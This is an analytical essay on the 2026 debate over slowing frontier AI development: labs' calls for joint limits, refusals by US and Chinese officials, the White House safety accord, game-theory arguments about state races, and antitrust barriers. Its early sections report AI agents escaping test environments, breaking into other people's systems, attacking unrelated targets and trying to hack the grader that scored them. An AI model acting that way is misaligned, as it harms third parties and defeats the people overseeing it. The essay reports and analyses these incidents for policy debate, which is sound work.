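If labs hurry mainly because of one another, they should want a slowdown that binds all of them, while a government that expects slow change should care much less. In the worked example, a joint slowdown was worth 7.2 points to the lab and 0.9 to the government. Washington would therefore probably refuse to help if labs drive the race, but it would also refuse if states do, because a government racing Beijing would not let its labs ease off. So the reasons officials gave and what the labs did afterwards are better evidence of who drives the race than the refusal itself.

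### What the labs asked for

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI labs asked the US government to support an international effort to slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that safety work can keep up. They presumably asked the government because no lab can arrange an international slowdown.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive made a similar appeal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that he was convinced because AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly by helping to build the next generation of AI, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

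The agents in the swarm attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack into the "grader" that evaluated their performance. They did little economic damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He urged every lab to act as though the incident had happened to it, since Anthropic and others had experienced milder ones.

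Amodei saw little point in the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he thought models were well worth studying, and that an extra year or two before they became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk. Labs would keep training models in the meantime, but take longer to make each one safe.

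Amodei proposed putting outside evaluators inside every lab, having companies in democratic countries agree to limit the rate of progress, and trying to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Amodei wrote that limits agreed between companies would need government support because some kinds of coordination are "legally challenging". He was probably referring to competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals.

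Musk replied "Dario is right" within hours, and Altman said OpenAI would take similar steps, according to *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. This was a rare agreement among three competitors, though Musk's post did not commit him to any action.

According to Global Times, Amodei wrote in the same essay that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger" and asked for continued chip controls and stronger measures against distillation. The next day he told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down.

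### Washington's answer

American officials replied within days, also citing China. On 15 September House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium on AI would make America lose its competitive edge to China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted labs to be accountable for what they created, but said it was important to stay ahead of China. Reuters reported both remarks, and Qi (2026) quoted them in the Global Times article *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*.

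Trump said, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" He told the United Nations that he rejected global control of AI. He also turned down calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at his September summit with Xi (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

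Johnson was arguing against a moratorium, which Amodei had not proposed, but Amodei's numbers give Johnson some support. Amodei wanted an extra year or two, and he estimated that the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If Chinese labs kept to their own pace, a one-year delay would use up that lead, and a two-year delay would put them 12 to 18 months ahead. Even a 24-month lead, the most Anthropic hoped for in its May paper, would barely cover a two-year delay.

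Amodei nevertheless wrote that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice the American lead. That could be true if chip controls widened the lead first, if China slowed down too, or if Chinese labs relied so much on copying American models that slower American progress would hold them back too. An official who doubted all three conditions could reasonably object.

It is less clear that fear of China was the officials' main reason. The same administration had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to Chinese companies in January. A government that put beating China first would hardly have let its rival buy the scarcest input to AI and then refused a slowdown because that rival was too close. Officials also had other reasons to refuse. Trump opposes federal legislation on AI, and Johnson said that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in a House task force's earlier report and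 that consensus was "elusive", according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. With that president and Congress, a binding slowdown would have been unlikely even if China had no AI industry.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Zuckerberg for Meta, Huang for Nvidia, president Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Musk for xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which own much of the computing power the labs use, did not sign.

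The document itself, "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", is one page of text and one of signatures. Each company training and deploying frontier models is to have four layers of controls and audits, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length:

1. Internal controls that monitor the models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should also ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
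2. An internal team with the power to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" who assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the teams and the auditors and makes sure that the company deals with the problems they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The accord creates no new legal duties (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Its wording about hacking came after Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models got from a test environment onto the internet and accessed other people's systems without permission, and after Meta and OpenAI disclosed similar escapes.

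Trump called the accord "morally binding" but announced no way of enforcing it. In early December his task force agreed on dates with the companies. By 31 December each is to have a team monitoring model safety, an outside auditor under contract and a published timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards, and aims to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. The commitments are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

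The accord covers some of what Amodei had asked for on safety checks, but nothing he had asked for on speed.

| Amodei's proposal, 12 September | The accord, 29 September |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with access like an employee's, who check training as well as finished models | An outside auditor or evaluator, with no stated level of access |
| Limits on the rate of progress, agreed by companies in democratic countries | Regular meetings about safety standards |
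| An attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments | Nothing |
| Government support for coordination that is legally difficult | A remark that laws may make sense later |

A lab could meet every term and still train its next model as fast as it liked. The first layer might slow it down, because a company that takes the controls seriously could find a problem halfway through training and have to stop. But the company itself would decide how serious the problem was.

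Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks treated it as the end of the matter and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Zuckerberg also called it a start. Amodei had gone to Washington as the best-known advocate of slowing down, but after the meeting he told reporters that everyone needed to work together to make sure "we can win" and "win safely".

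### Beijing's answer

The Chinese government dismissed the American proposal before Washington had properly answered it. Asked about Amodei's essay on 14 September, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun warned that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global governance of AI. He called for open and inclusive development of AI for everyone.

State media were blunter. Global Times interviewed several Chinese analysts who saw the slowdown as a way to keep the American lead. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that someone who is ahead and finds it harder to stay there will want everybody else to slow down. He predicted that no company would actually do it, because they all "want others to slow down while they keep running". As evidence of real progress by Chinese labs, the newspaper cited Stanford's annual AI Index, which put the gap between the best American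 and Chinese models at 2.7%, and a Hugging Face report that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on the site, more than American ones.

Global Times has an interest in discrediting Amodei, because that also discredits the export controls he wants. But his essay made this easy, because a competitor asked to limit its speed will probably distrust both proposals if the same text also asks for limits on its chips on the grounds that its success would be dangerous.

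Chinese officials warned about the risks of AI while rejecting US calls to slow its development (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). On the weekend Amodei published his essay, China's minister of state security published one listing six principal risks from AI, including a threat to the security of the political regime. A ruling party can fear that AI will weaken its control over society and still want more AI, especially if it fears dependence on foreigners at least as much.

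Eric Xu, the chairman of Huawei, argued that Chinese labs should build faster because they could not yet see the risks that American labs were reporting (Stan, 2026, *‘Speed up their pace’*). Xu has a commercial interest in this argument, since Huawei makes the chips that Chinese labs would need. But his premise is plausible, and an Oxford researcher agreed with it. A lab whose agents have never broken out of a test has less direct evidence of the danger than OpenAI has. If he is right, Chinese labs may not start to worry until they have caught up with the models that worried Amodei.

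On 2 December senior Chinese advisers replied in more detail at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum in Hong Kong. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI. He opposed restricting AI's development over "one concern or another" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*).

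Gao did accept limits on systems that could exceed their original design or rewrite their own goals, according to Kanchwala (2026). *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* draws on the South China Morning Post's account of the forum. Gao's position comes close to Amodei's worry about AI building its own successors, which the panel agreed the industry is already dealing with. Xue Lan, who heads an institute for AI governance at Tsinghua, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross its limits. Gong Ke, the executive director of a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace rather than powerful people with vested interests. He also urged compulsory incident reporting, which the American accord does not require.

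The advisers do not speak for the leadership, but their priority fits the government's published plans, which are about putting AI to use. That priority doesn't show that Beijing is racing to AGI, because a country that is behind in any industry has reason to refuse a freeze that would keep it behind. Nobody at the forum is reported to have said that China must get to AGI first.

### The companies' own argument

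The officials who turned the labs down were repeating an argument that companies, including OpenAI, had made to Washington for years. Even Amodei conceded in 2025 that opponents of safety laws were right to fear China jumping ahead.

Anthropic's version always included holding China back with chip controls and then using part of the lead for safety. Tarun Chhabra made the case for the first part in written testimony to senators in December 2025. He said that the Biden administration had not acted decisively or quickly enough to extend America's lead, and that access to chips was the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap (Chhabra, 2025). For a senator who accepts that, the simplest conclusion is that nothing should slow American labs down. The case for a lab slowing down anyway depends on several further assumptions, including that takeoff will be fast and that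 the chip controls will work.

Companies had spent years making the argument familiar, but Johnson and Bessent could have thought of it without help. Politicians have long cited foreign competition as a reason not to regulate. In September, officials could use the argument against Amodei without having to defend its premises, because he had already endorsed most of them.

### Three readings

The accord and the refusals could mean that the state now drives the race, by allowing the labs to keep their pace in order to beat China. Before 2026 it was hard to tell whether Washington was permitting the race or just staying out of the way, since the labs mostly wanted to be left alone. The best evidence so far of a state-driven race is that when some lab leaders asked for joint limits in 2026, the president and the Speaker refused, citing a race with China.

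The view that rivalry between the two states drives the race has weak points. Officials refused to slow the labs, but they are not known to have ordered any lab to speed up, and Trump's accord does not stop a company from slowing down. When Anthropic announced in November that it had delayed training its next model, it did not need anyone's permission. An administration that wanted the fastest possible race against China might have objected. Trump also dislikes regulation of industries with no Chinese rival, and that general dislike would explain most of what he did.

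The labs' behaviour around the time of the essay fits the second reading, that they are still driving the race. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, and Anthropic had not paused or slowed its work when Amodei published, according to the Wall Street Journal. Anthropic had also agreed to buy computing power for $35 billion from Lambda, $45 billion from Nscale and more than $100 billion over ten years from Amazon, and was paying SpaceX about $1.25 billion a month, according to Global Times. Those contracts are compatible with pacing, because safety research and customers also use chips, but they would be odd for a company that expected to grow slowly.

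On the day of the accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. In company emails, executives called for faster testing, according to Duball. No official is known to have asked them to hurry. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, blamed "race dynamics" among developers for unsafe decisions whose consequences fall on the public, and called for regulation and legal liability.

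Any one lab could slow down whenever it liked, and both Amodei and Altman later said that their companies had done so in recent months. Altman said it had put his company at a real competitive disadvantage. Outsiders can't check how much either lab slowed, and a lab that loses time fixing safety problems may describe the delay as restraint. But the labs could not safely agree on joint limits on their own. They still set the pace, but by September 2026 the government was also keeping them from joint limits that some of them said they wanted.

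The third reading is that the labs' call for a slowdown was insincere. Sacks and Global Times both took this view, though they agree on very little. Sacks wrote, "Stop pretending the motive for slowdown is purely altruistic," and called the proposal "regulatory capture", in which an industry steers the rules to protect itself. He had long worried about licensing, while the Chinese analysts' concern was chips. Liu Dian of Fudan University told Global Times that established companies could absorb the cost of audits and tests, but smaller ones would struggle.

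The timing of Amodei's essay looks bad for Anthropic. It came out the day after Reuters reported that the company hoped to raise $100 billion by selling shares to the public. Zhang Xiaorong, the director of a Beijing technology institute, suggested that the essay would let Anthropic present any weakness in revenue as responsible leadership. Amodei also wrote that labs could slow down together without losing their commercial advantage, which is the sort of slowdown a market leader would want. Talk of restraint has not hurt Anthropic much with investors. The sale went well, and the company's shares rose when it announced the training delay.

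On the other hand, more than 1,100 lab employees had made a similar request two months earlier. Musk has less to gain from preserving the current ranking because xAI trails Anthropic and OpenAI, although Anthropic's payments to SpaceX give him some interest in Anthropic's success. Altman said that OpenAI would delay its share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", though it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time. Anthropic was already in trouble with the administration, and Basu described Amodei as a "bogeyman" for Trump's supporters, so more talk of danger was unlikely to win him support in the White House.

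If the labs wanted to capture their regulator, they gained very little. The accord binds only the six companies that signed it, so they pay for the auditors and their smaller competitors pay nothing. The labs would have gained much more from the compulsory rules that the government refused to write.

The request can't show whether Amodei was sincere, because a frightened lab and a cynical one would both ask for limits that bind everybody. Slowing down while rivals don't is stronger evidence of sincerity, because the lab gives something up. Anthropic's training delay is the clearest public case so far, though some outsiders doubt that the company gave up much.

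## Whether persuading governments of a fast takeoff would slow the race

When lab leaders asked for joint limits in September 2026, officials in Washington and Beijing turned them down. One obvious remedy is to convince officials that takeoff will be fast. Supporters and critics of this idea both expect that governments would then do something drastic, but they disagree about whether governments would slow AI development or start a crash programme.

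### The argument for telling them

The case for persuading governments has four premises:

1. Officials who expect a fast takeoff will also fear losing control of the AI.
2. They will therefore want a slowdown, and they can impose one on all their country's labs at once.
3. They can negotiate with the other government, which no lab can do.
4. The other government will hold back too, or at least won't use the time to overtake.

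Governments clearly have the power the second premise requires. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's newest models in a single afternoon. A persuaded government would also have a motive, since in the worked example a joint slowdown was worth far more to the player who expected a fast takeoff. *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's plan for delaying superintelligence, relies on similar reasoning. According to Lawfare, the plan has the United States and China prevent a race by being extremely open with each other about their AI research.

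The first premise is much weaker, because a person can believe both that AI will improve very quickly and that people will stay in charge of it.

### The argument that it would backfire

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list four assumptions behind the view that a country should race to AGI: that AGI is feasible soon, that it would give whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage, that the country's security depends on who controls it, and that some rival is racing or likely to race.

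Many American officials already accept the assumptions about security and rivals. In clips that Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) played in June, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race", and Bessent wanted to keep the American lead. Officials who thought AGI was overhyped, like David Sacks, had no reason to launch a crash programme to build it. Convincing them of a fast takeoff would give them the two assumptions they lack.

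Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that governments would reach this conclusion by themselves. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, perhaps after an AI hacked critical systems on its own. He expected some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading labs would merge more or less voluntarily, the core researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would spend trillions on chips and power. The government would not have to own the labs, and he compared the likely arrangement to the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing.

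Aschenbrenner predicted this and also wanted it to happen. He thought private companies could not keep out Chinese spies, and that no chief executive should command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal.

By December 2026, with two years left in his forecast, he was partly right. OpenAI's agents had attacked another company's systems, and the labs had signed voluntary commitments at the White House. But the labs had not merged, and private investors were still paying for nearly everything.

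He also gave the best reason for informing officials early, even if they respond by racing. If they are going to be convinced anyway, he argued, it should happen a couple of years before an intelligence explosion rather than in the middle of one, because they will need time to secure the labs and learn the subject. After Einstein's letter of 1939, he noted, the American government gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000 for his research, and its uranium committee later ignored a British report on the bomb for months. The argument holds only if officials are bound to be convinced eventually. If they might otherwise stay sceptical for another decade, telling them now could start a state race that would not have happened.

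### The Commission's proposal

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission shows how officials can adopt one part of the labs' outlook and leave the rest. The first of the 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 members voted to approve, was a Manhattan Project for AGI. The report defined AGI as something that would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". Under this plan, Washington would have funded the race and tried to set its pace. Congress would have authorised multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary would have given the industry's supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first.

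The recommendation contains nothing about safety. Axios (2025) asked Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had proposed the idea, in February about the danger of humans losing control of AGI. He replied that he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese one, and added that there were "definitely risks along the way". His preference for American ownership doesn't address the danger, because owning AGI doesn't help if nobody can control it. Randall Schriver, the vice chair, was more worried that Americans would be "complacent and asleep at the switch as China surged ahead".

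The commissioners were more likely than most officials to see AGI as a contest, because Congress created the commission to study the security risks of America's economic relationship with China. The journalist Garrison Lovely wrote in The Obsolete Newsletter that they had based their proposal on "threadbare evidence". Congress is not known to have acted on the proposal.

### Whether a state race defeats itself

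Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman published *The Manhattan Trap* a month after the Commission's report. Katzke and Futerman grant the assumptions that make racing attractive and try to show that the same assumptions make it self-defeating. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Racing makes sense only if the first superintelligence gives its owner a decisive military advantage. It must therefore arrive in a sudden leap, since rivals could keep up with gradual gains, and it must be able to overcome nuclear deterrence.
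2. A rival that understands this will see the project as a threat to its survival and may attack before it is finished.
3. A sudden leap leaves little time to develop ways of controlling the AI, and an AI that can defeat any army also threatens the country that built it.
4. If control holds, the few people in charge of the AI could overpower their own country's institutions.
5. Each state should therefore prefer that nobody races, and will hold back if it trusts the other to do the same.

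They consider three reasons a rival might not attack. It might not understand what is coming, but then it isn't racing and there is no need to race it. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely given the size of the data centres and the skill of foreign spies. Or the rival might think it could win, but then the race would be so close that nobody would have time to spare for safety. They underrate a fourth possibility, that the rival understands what is coming but is too afraid of nuclear retaliation to attack. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless, though they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

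Rendall and colleagues also identify a drawback of persuading governments. Policymakers who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction will underestimate the danger of losing control of it, but they also have no reason to start a war to stop someone else from building it. Convincing them that superintelligence is possible would remove that protection against war.

The step about control gives better reasons to think a loss of control would be bad than to think it is likely. Katzke and Futerman take no position on the overall likelihood, but argue that a faster leap raises it. Some people in the labs would reply that safety research speeds up too, since the most capable models are the best ones to study and may do some of the research themselves. An official who heard that reply could believe a fast takeoff is coming and still expect it to go well.

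Aschenbrenner used the fear of concentrated power to argue for a government project, since he trusted elected officials more than company bosses. Katzke and Futerman answer that a small group inside a government could also seize control. That risk ought to worry voters and members of Congress, but it may not deter a president who would be in charge of the project.

Their case for trust uses a table of payoffs. Each state gets 10 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If q is the chance that the other side holds back, the expected payoff is 10q for holding back and 2q + (1 − q) for racing. Holding back is better whenever q is above one in nine, so even a suspicious government would hold back.

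That result depends heavily on the lone racer's payoff of 2. An official who puts that payoff at 9, almost as good as the 10 for mutual restraint, would do better to hold back only if the other side is more likely than not to hold back too. One who believes in the speed and the prize but not the danger would put it above 10, and would then do better to race however much they trusted the other side. The trap therefore applies only to people who already believe that winning is dangerous.

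Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about inspections because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. That would be true of a secret government site, but it is less true of the current race, in which companies train frontier models and also sell access to them. If labs drive the race, inspectors may find no separate project to inspect.

### Overtaken, at war or out of control

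Rendall and colleagues set out three risks of a race between states. The first is that the United States could be overtaken, since at most one country can win. Aschenbrenner's plan to build a lead and then use part of it for safety depends on this not happening. Rendall and colleagues object that the plan also requires China not to attack in the meantime and the US government to care about using the lead for safety.

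War could start by accident as well as deliberately. AI is harder to count than missiles, so each side might misjudge the balance of power and think it would win. To save time in a crisis, both might also let machines make more decisions, perhaps including decisions about nuclear weapons. Tensions over Taiwan and its chip factories would become even more dangerous.

Unlike past arms races, a race to AGI carries the risk of loss of control. Building AGI without regard for safety is quicker and easier, so the least careful competitor may build it first. Secrecy would also make it harder for researchers to share what they learn and for the public to object.

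Private labs already run some of the risk of losing control of AI, so a race between governments should be compared with the labs' race. Merging each country's labs would stop them cutting corners to beat one another, but the two remaining teams would be more hostile to each other. In the Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model, these effects roughly cancel out, because two teams that would hate to lose to each other run about the same risk of disaster as five moderately hostile ones, or slightly less. But the model leaves out war and the government money that would speed the teams up.

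### Speed, danger and the rival

Even officials who accept the danger may decide to race, as another of Katzke and Futerman's examples shows. Suppose the United States is about to develop superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. A state that cares only about its own survival sees Chinese dominance and human extinction as equally bad, so it chooses the 10% risk. The first row of the table is their example, and the other rows change the numbers to show what persuasion might do.

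| What American officials believe | Risk of losing control if America builds it | Chance that China builds it if America doesn't | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katzke and Futerman's example | 10% | 20% | Build |
| Takeoff is fast but safe | 0% | 20% | Build |
| Takeoff is fast and dangerous | 30% | 20% | Hold back |
| The same, and China now expects a fast takeoff too | 30% | 50% | Build |
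| The same, with an agreement China will probably keep | 30% | 10% | Hold back |

Officials who are told that takeoff will be fast, but not that it is dangerous, always build. Telling them about the danger is enough to stop them only if they don't also come to expect China to go ahead. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind, much as some Americans in the Cold War said "Better dead than Red". Officials would decide differently if they thought extinction much worse than Chinese rule, and in the original example it would have to be a little over twice as bad.

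Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who worked on AI strategy, has tried to convey both parts of the message. In his talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness* he distinguished a race with China for economic and military supremacy from a race towards superintelligence, and warned that "Conflating these races invites catastrophe." He wanted America to dominate the first without causing disaster in the second. Officials may find that advice hard to follow, because both races involve the same labs, chips and models.

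### Officials who did believe it

The closest thing to a real test is the Biden administration, whose key officials reportedly came to expect a fast takeoff after ChatGPT appeared. They tightened limits on chips for China, asked the labs for voluntary safety tests, and in October 2023 ordered developers of the largest models to report their test results. In January 2025 Biden signed an order opening federal land to AI data centres. The administration did not slow down any American lab, nor did it start a Manhattan Project for AI.

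American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. This is some evidence that governments can negotiate, though neither side gave up anything it was building.

It is uncertain how much of this came from beliefs about takeoff. Ben Buchanan, Biden's adviser on AI, says in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that the chip controls made sense without assumptions about AGI, and that officials justified them by what the chips could do for nuclear weapons and codebreaking. He would never advise a country to "bank its entire future on superintelligence", or to give up its lead in AI. He also thinks a lead only gives a country time, and that the country gets "zero points" if it wastes it. Buchanan may be playing down AGI's role now that the idea is politically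 awkward, but the controls came before ChatGPT.

On the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, described the administration's China policy as "compete like hell" while managing the competition to avoid conflict. He thinks that approach could still work with very powerful AI. It was never tested much, because his colleagues expected such AI to arrive after they left office. An official who expected such AI next year might be more willing to halt a lab or take one over.

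Trump's officials give less reason to think that warning governments would slow the race. Vance knew the *AI 2027* scenario when he told the New York Times in May 2025 that he worried China would not pause if America did. When Senator Sanders called for international cooperation on AI in 2026, Bessent replied that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard", as Transformer reported. Bessent was using safety as an argument for winning the race. Sanders later called for a pause, but unlike administration officials, he doesn't have to answer for what China does next.

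Experiments would separate the effect of the message from the effect of the politics. The closest example in this debate is a war game by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, cited by Katzke and Futerman, in which players who fell behind in a race to radically transformative AI regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Because the game takes such AI as given, it can suggest how convinced leaders might behave, but not whether a warning would convince them. The 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues use asked 2,778 AI experts about the technology, so it provides little evidence about officials. Researchers could test the question more directly by briefing one group of officials on speed alone and another on speed and danger, then asking both whether they preferred a pause or a crash programme.

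### What Beijing would conclude

Chinese leaders would judge an American change of mind mainly by what Washington did next. If it gave the labs DX ratings and multiyear contracts, Beijing could reasonably infer that the Americans believed AI could give them a decisive advantage and intended to get it. In Katzke and Futerman's terms, China would then have woken up, and it might start racing too.

A request for a joint slowdown would be more reassuring, but Chinese analysts treated Amodei's as a trick to preserve the American lead. The same request would probably look worse coming from a government that was still tightening chip controls. Limits that Washington imposed on its own labs first would be harder to dismiss because they would put America at a disadvantage. But they would also give Chinese labs a chance to overtake American ones, and a Chinese official who expected a fast takeoff but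 did not think it dangerous would want to take that chance.

Beijing's reaction also depends on how easily it thinks it can catch up. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Sullivan and Tal Feldman treat this as one of the main uncertainties, along with whether superintelligence is coming and whether China is racing at all. If Chinese leaders share the view of Tencent's chief scientist that their teams can quickly copy whatever works, an American crash programme would alarm them less, and they would have more reason to steal its results than to bomb its data centres.

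American researchers could also tell Beijing about the danger without emphasising what the winner would gain. Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing ways to keep AI under control, as the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No country gains from a rival losing control of its AI. But the model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe suggests that sharing could backfire if it made a cautious government willing to go ahead.

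## Which interventions fit a race driven by labs

Officials may never expect a fast takeoff, so it matters which measures could slow the race without changing their minds. A lab can slow down on its own, labs can agree on limits, Congress can impose them, Washington can widen the American lead by withholding chips from China, and the two governments can make a deal. These measures bind different people, and some would do little if governments turned out to be setting the pace.

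### One lab slowing down alone

A lab can slow down without anyone's permission, so the takeoff belief gap doesn't prevent it from doing so, but its decision doesn't bind other labs. In the worked example, a lab that slowed while its rivals rushed lost 8 points. Anthropic likewise wrote in its June report on self-improvement that a pause by one lab would achieve much less than a joint pause. Five days later it released two new models, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026).

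Amodei hopes that a careful lab can change the others by example. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. That probably works for practices that require little sacrifice, such as publishing a risk report. But a lab that slows down loses customers, so a few job candidates are unlikely to persuade a rival to do it. Amodei also concedes that the method works best for the leading company. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Anthropic is therefore racing to superintelligence in order to race on safety, and drawing other labs into both races.

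Labs also have a selfish reason to go slower. Avi Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. A steadier pace might have been just as fast. But if that were clearly true, labs would already have slowed down. Perhaps they haven't because each expects the next accident to happen to another lab.

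If governments set the pace, one cautious lab matters even less, because the state can turn to another lab. After the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over the military use of Anthropic's models, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other technology firms, including OpenAI and Google, to run their AI on its classified networks.

### An agreement among the labs

If labs are driving the race, a joint limit would remove their main reason to hurry. The obstacle is US antitrust law, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade, and a promise by rivals to develop their products more slowly looks a lot like one.

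*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Nicholas Felstead, 2025) explains that courts judge such agreements in two ways. They usually condemn agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output "per se", without considering the reasons for them. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A joint pause restricts output, so it risks being condemned per se.

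Felstead examines four versions of a scheme, proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which labs stop work when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities.

| Version | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each lab decides for itself, under public pressure | Little, since nobody has agreed to anything |
| Pausing agreement | Labs sign a contract to stop when any signatory's model fails | Considerable |
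| Shared auditor | Each lab signs separately with the same auditor, who tells all of them to stop when one fails | Uncertain, though independent and objective tests might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason |
| Legal requirement | A law or regulator orders the pause | None |

The risk has already led to a lawsuit, which four paying subscribers to AI services filed against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies had agreed to slow down and so made the subscriptions less valuable. Their evidence includes the public replies in which Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei's proposals. The subscribers will have to prove an actual agreement, because courts have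 held that competitors who only watch and follow one another don't break Section 1. The subscribers don't object to a lab slowing down by itself, or to labs asking Congress for regulation.

Amodei had asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. The request drew criticism from people who agree on little else. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies want regulations and an exemption at the same time (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. The administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). On the other side of politics,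 Hanley and Rao (2026) called it "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

Antitrust specialists are less worried. Most of those who answered the question about an exemption in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed one but welcomed guidance, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it would challenge a plan. Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks existing law gives labs more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

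Guidance has limits, however. One member of the Chamber's panel cited a 1978 Supreme Court case about the National Society of Professional Engineers. The society had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public, and the Court refused to accept safety as a defence. Agencies also can't stop state attorneys general or private plaintiffs from suing, so a favourable letter from the Justice Department would not have prevented the September lawsuit.

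A clearance that met these objections would have to be narrow. It could cover one practice, such as waiting before using a new model for research, but not prices or customers. Someone other than the labs would judge whether a model had failed. The clearance would need an expiry date, and terms that smaller companies could meet, because Ferguson objected that the labs wanted protection from new competitors. Full protection from private lawsuits would probably take an act of Congress, and a Congress willing to pass one could order the slowdown directly.

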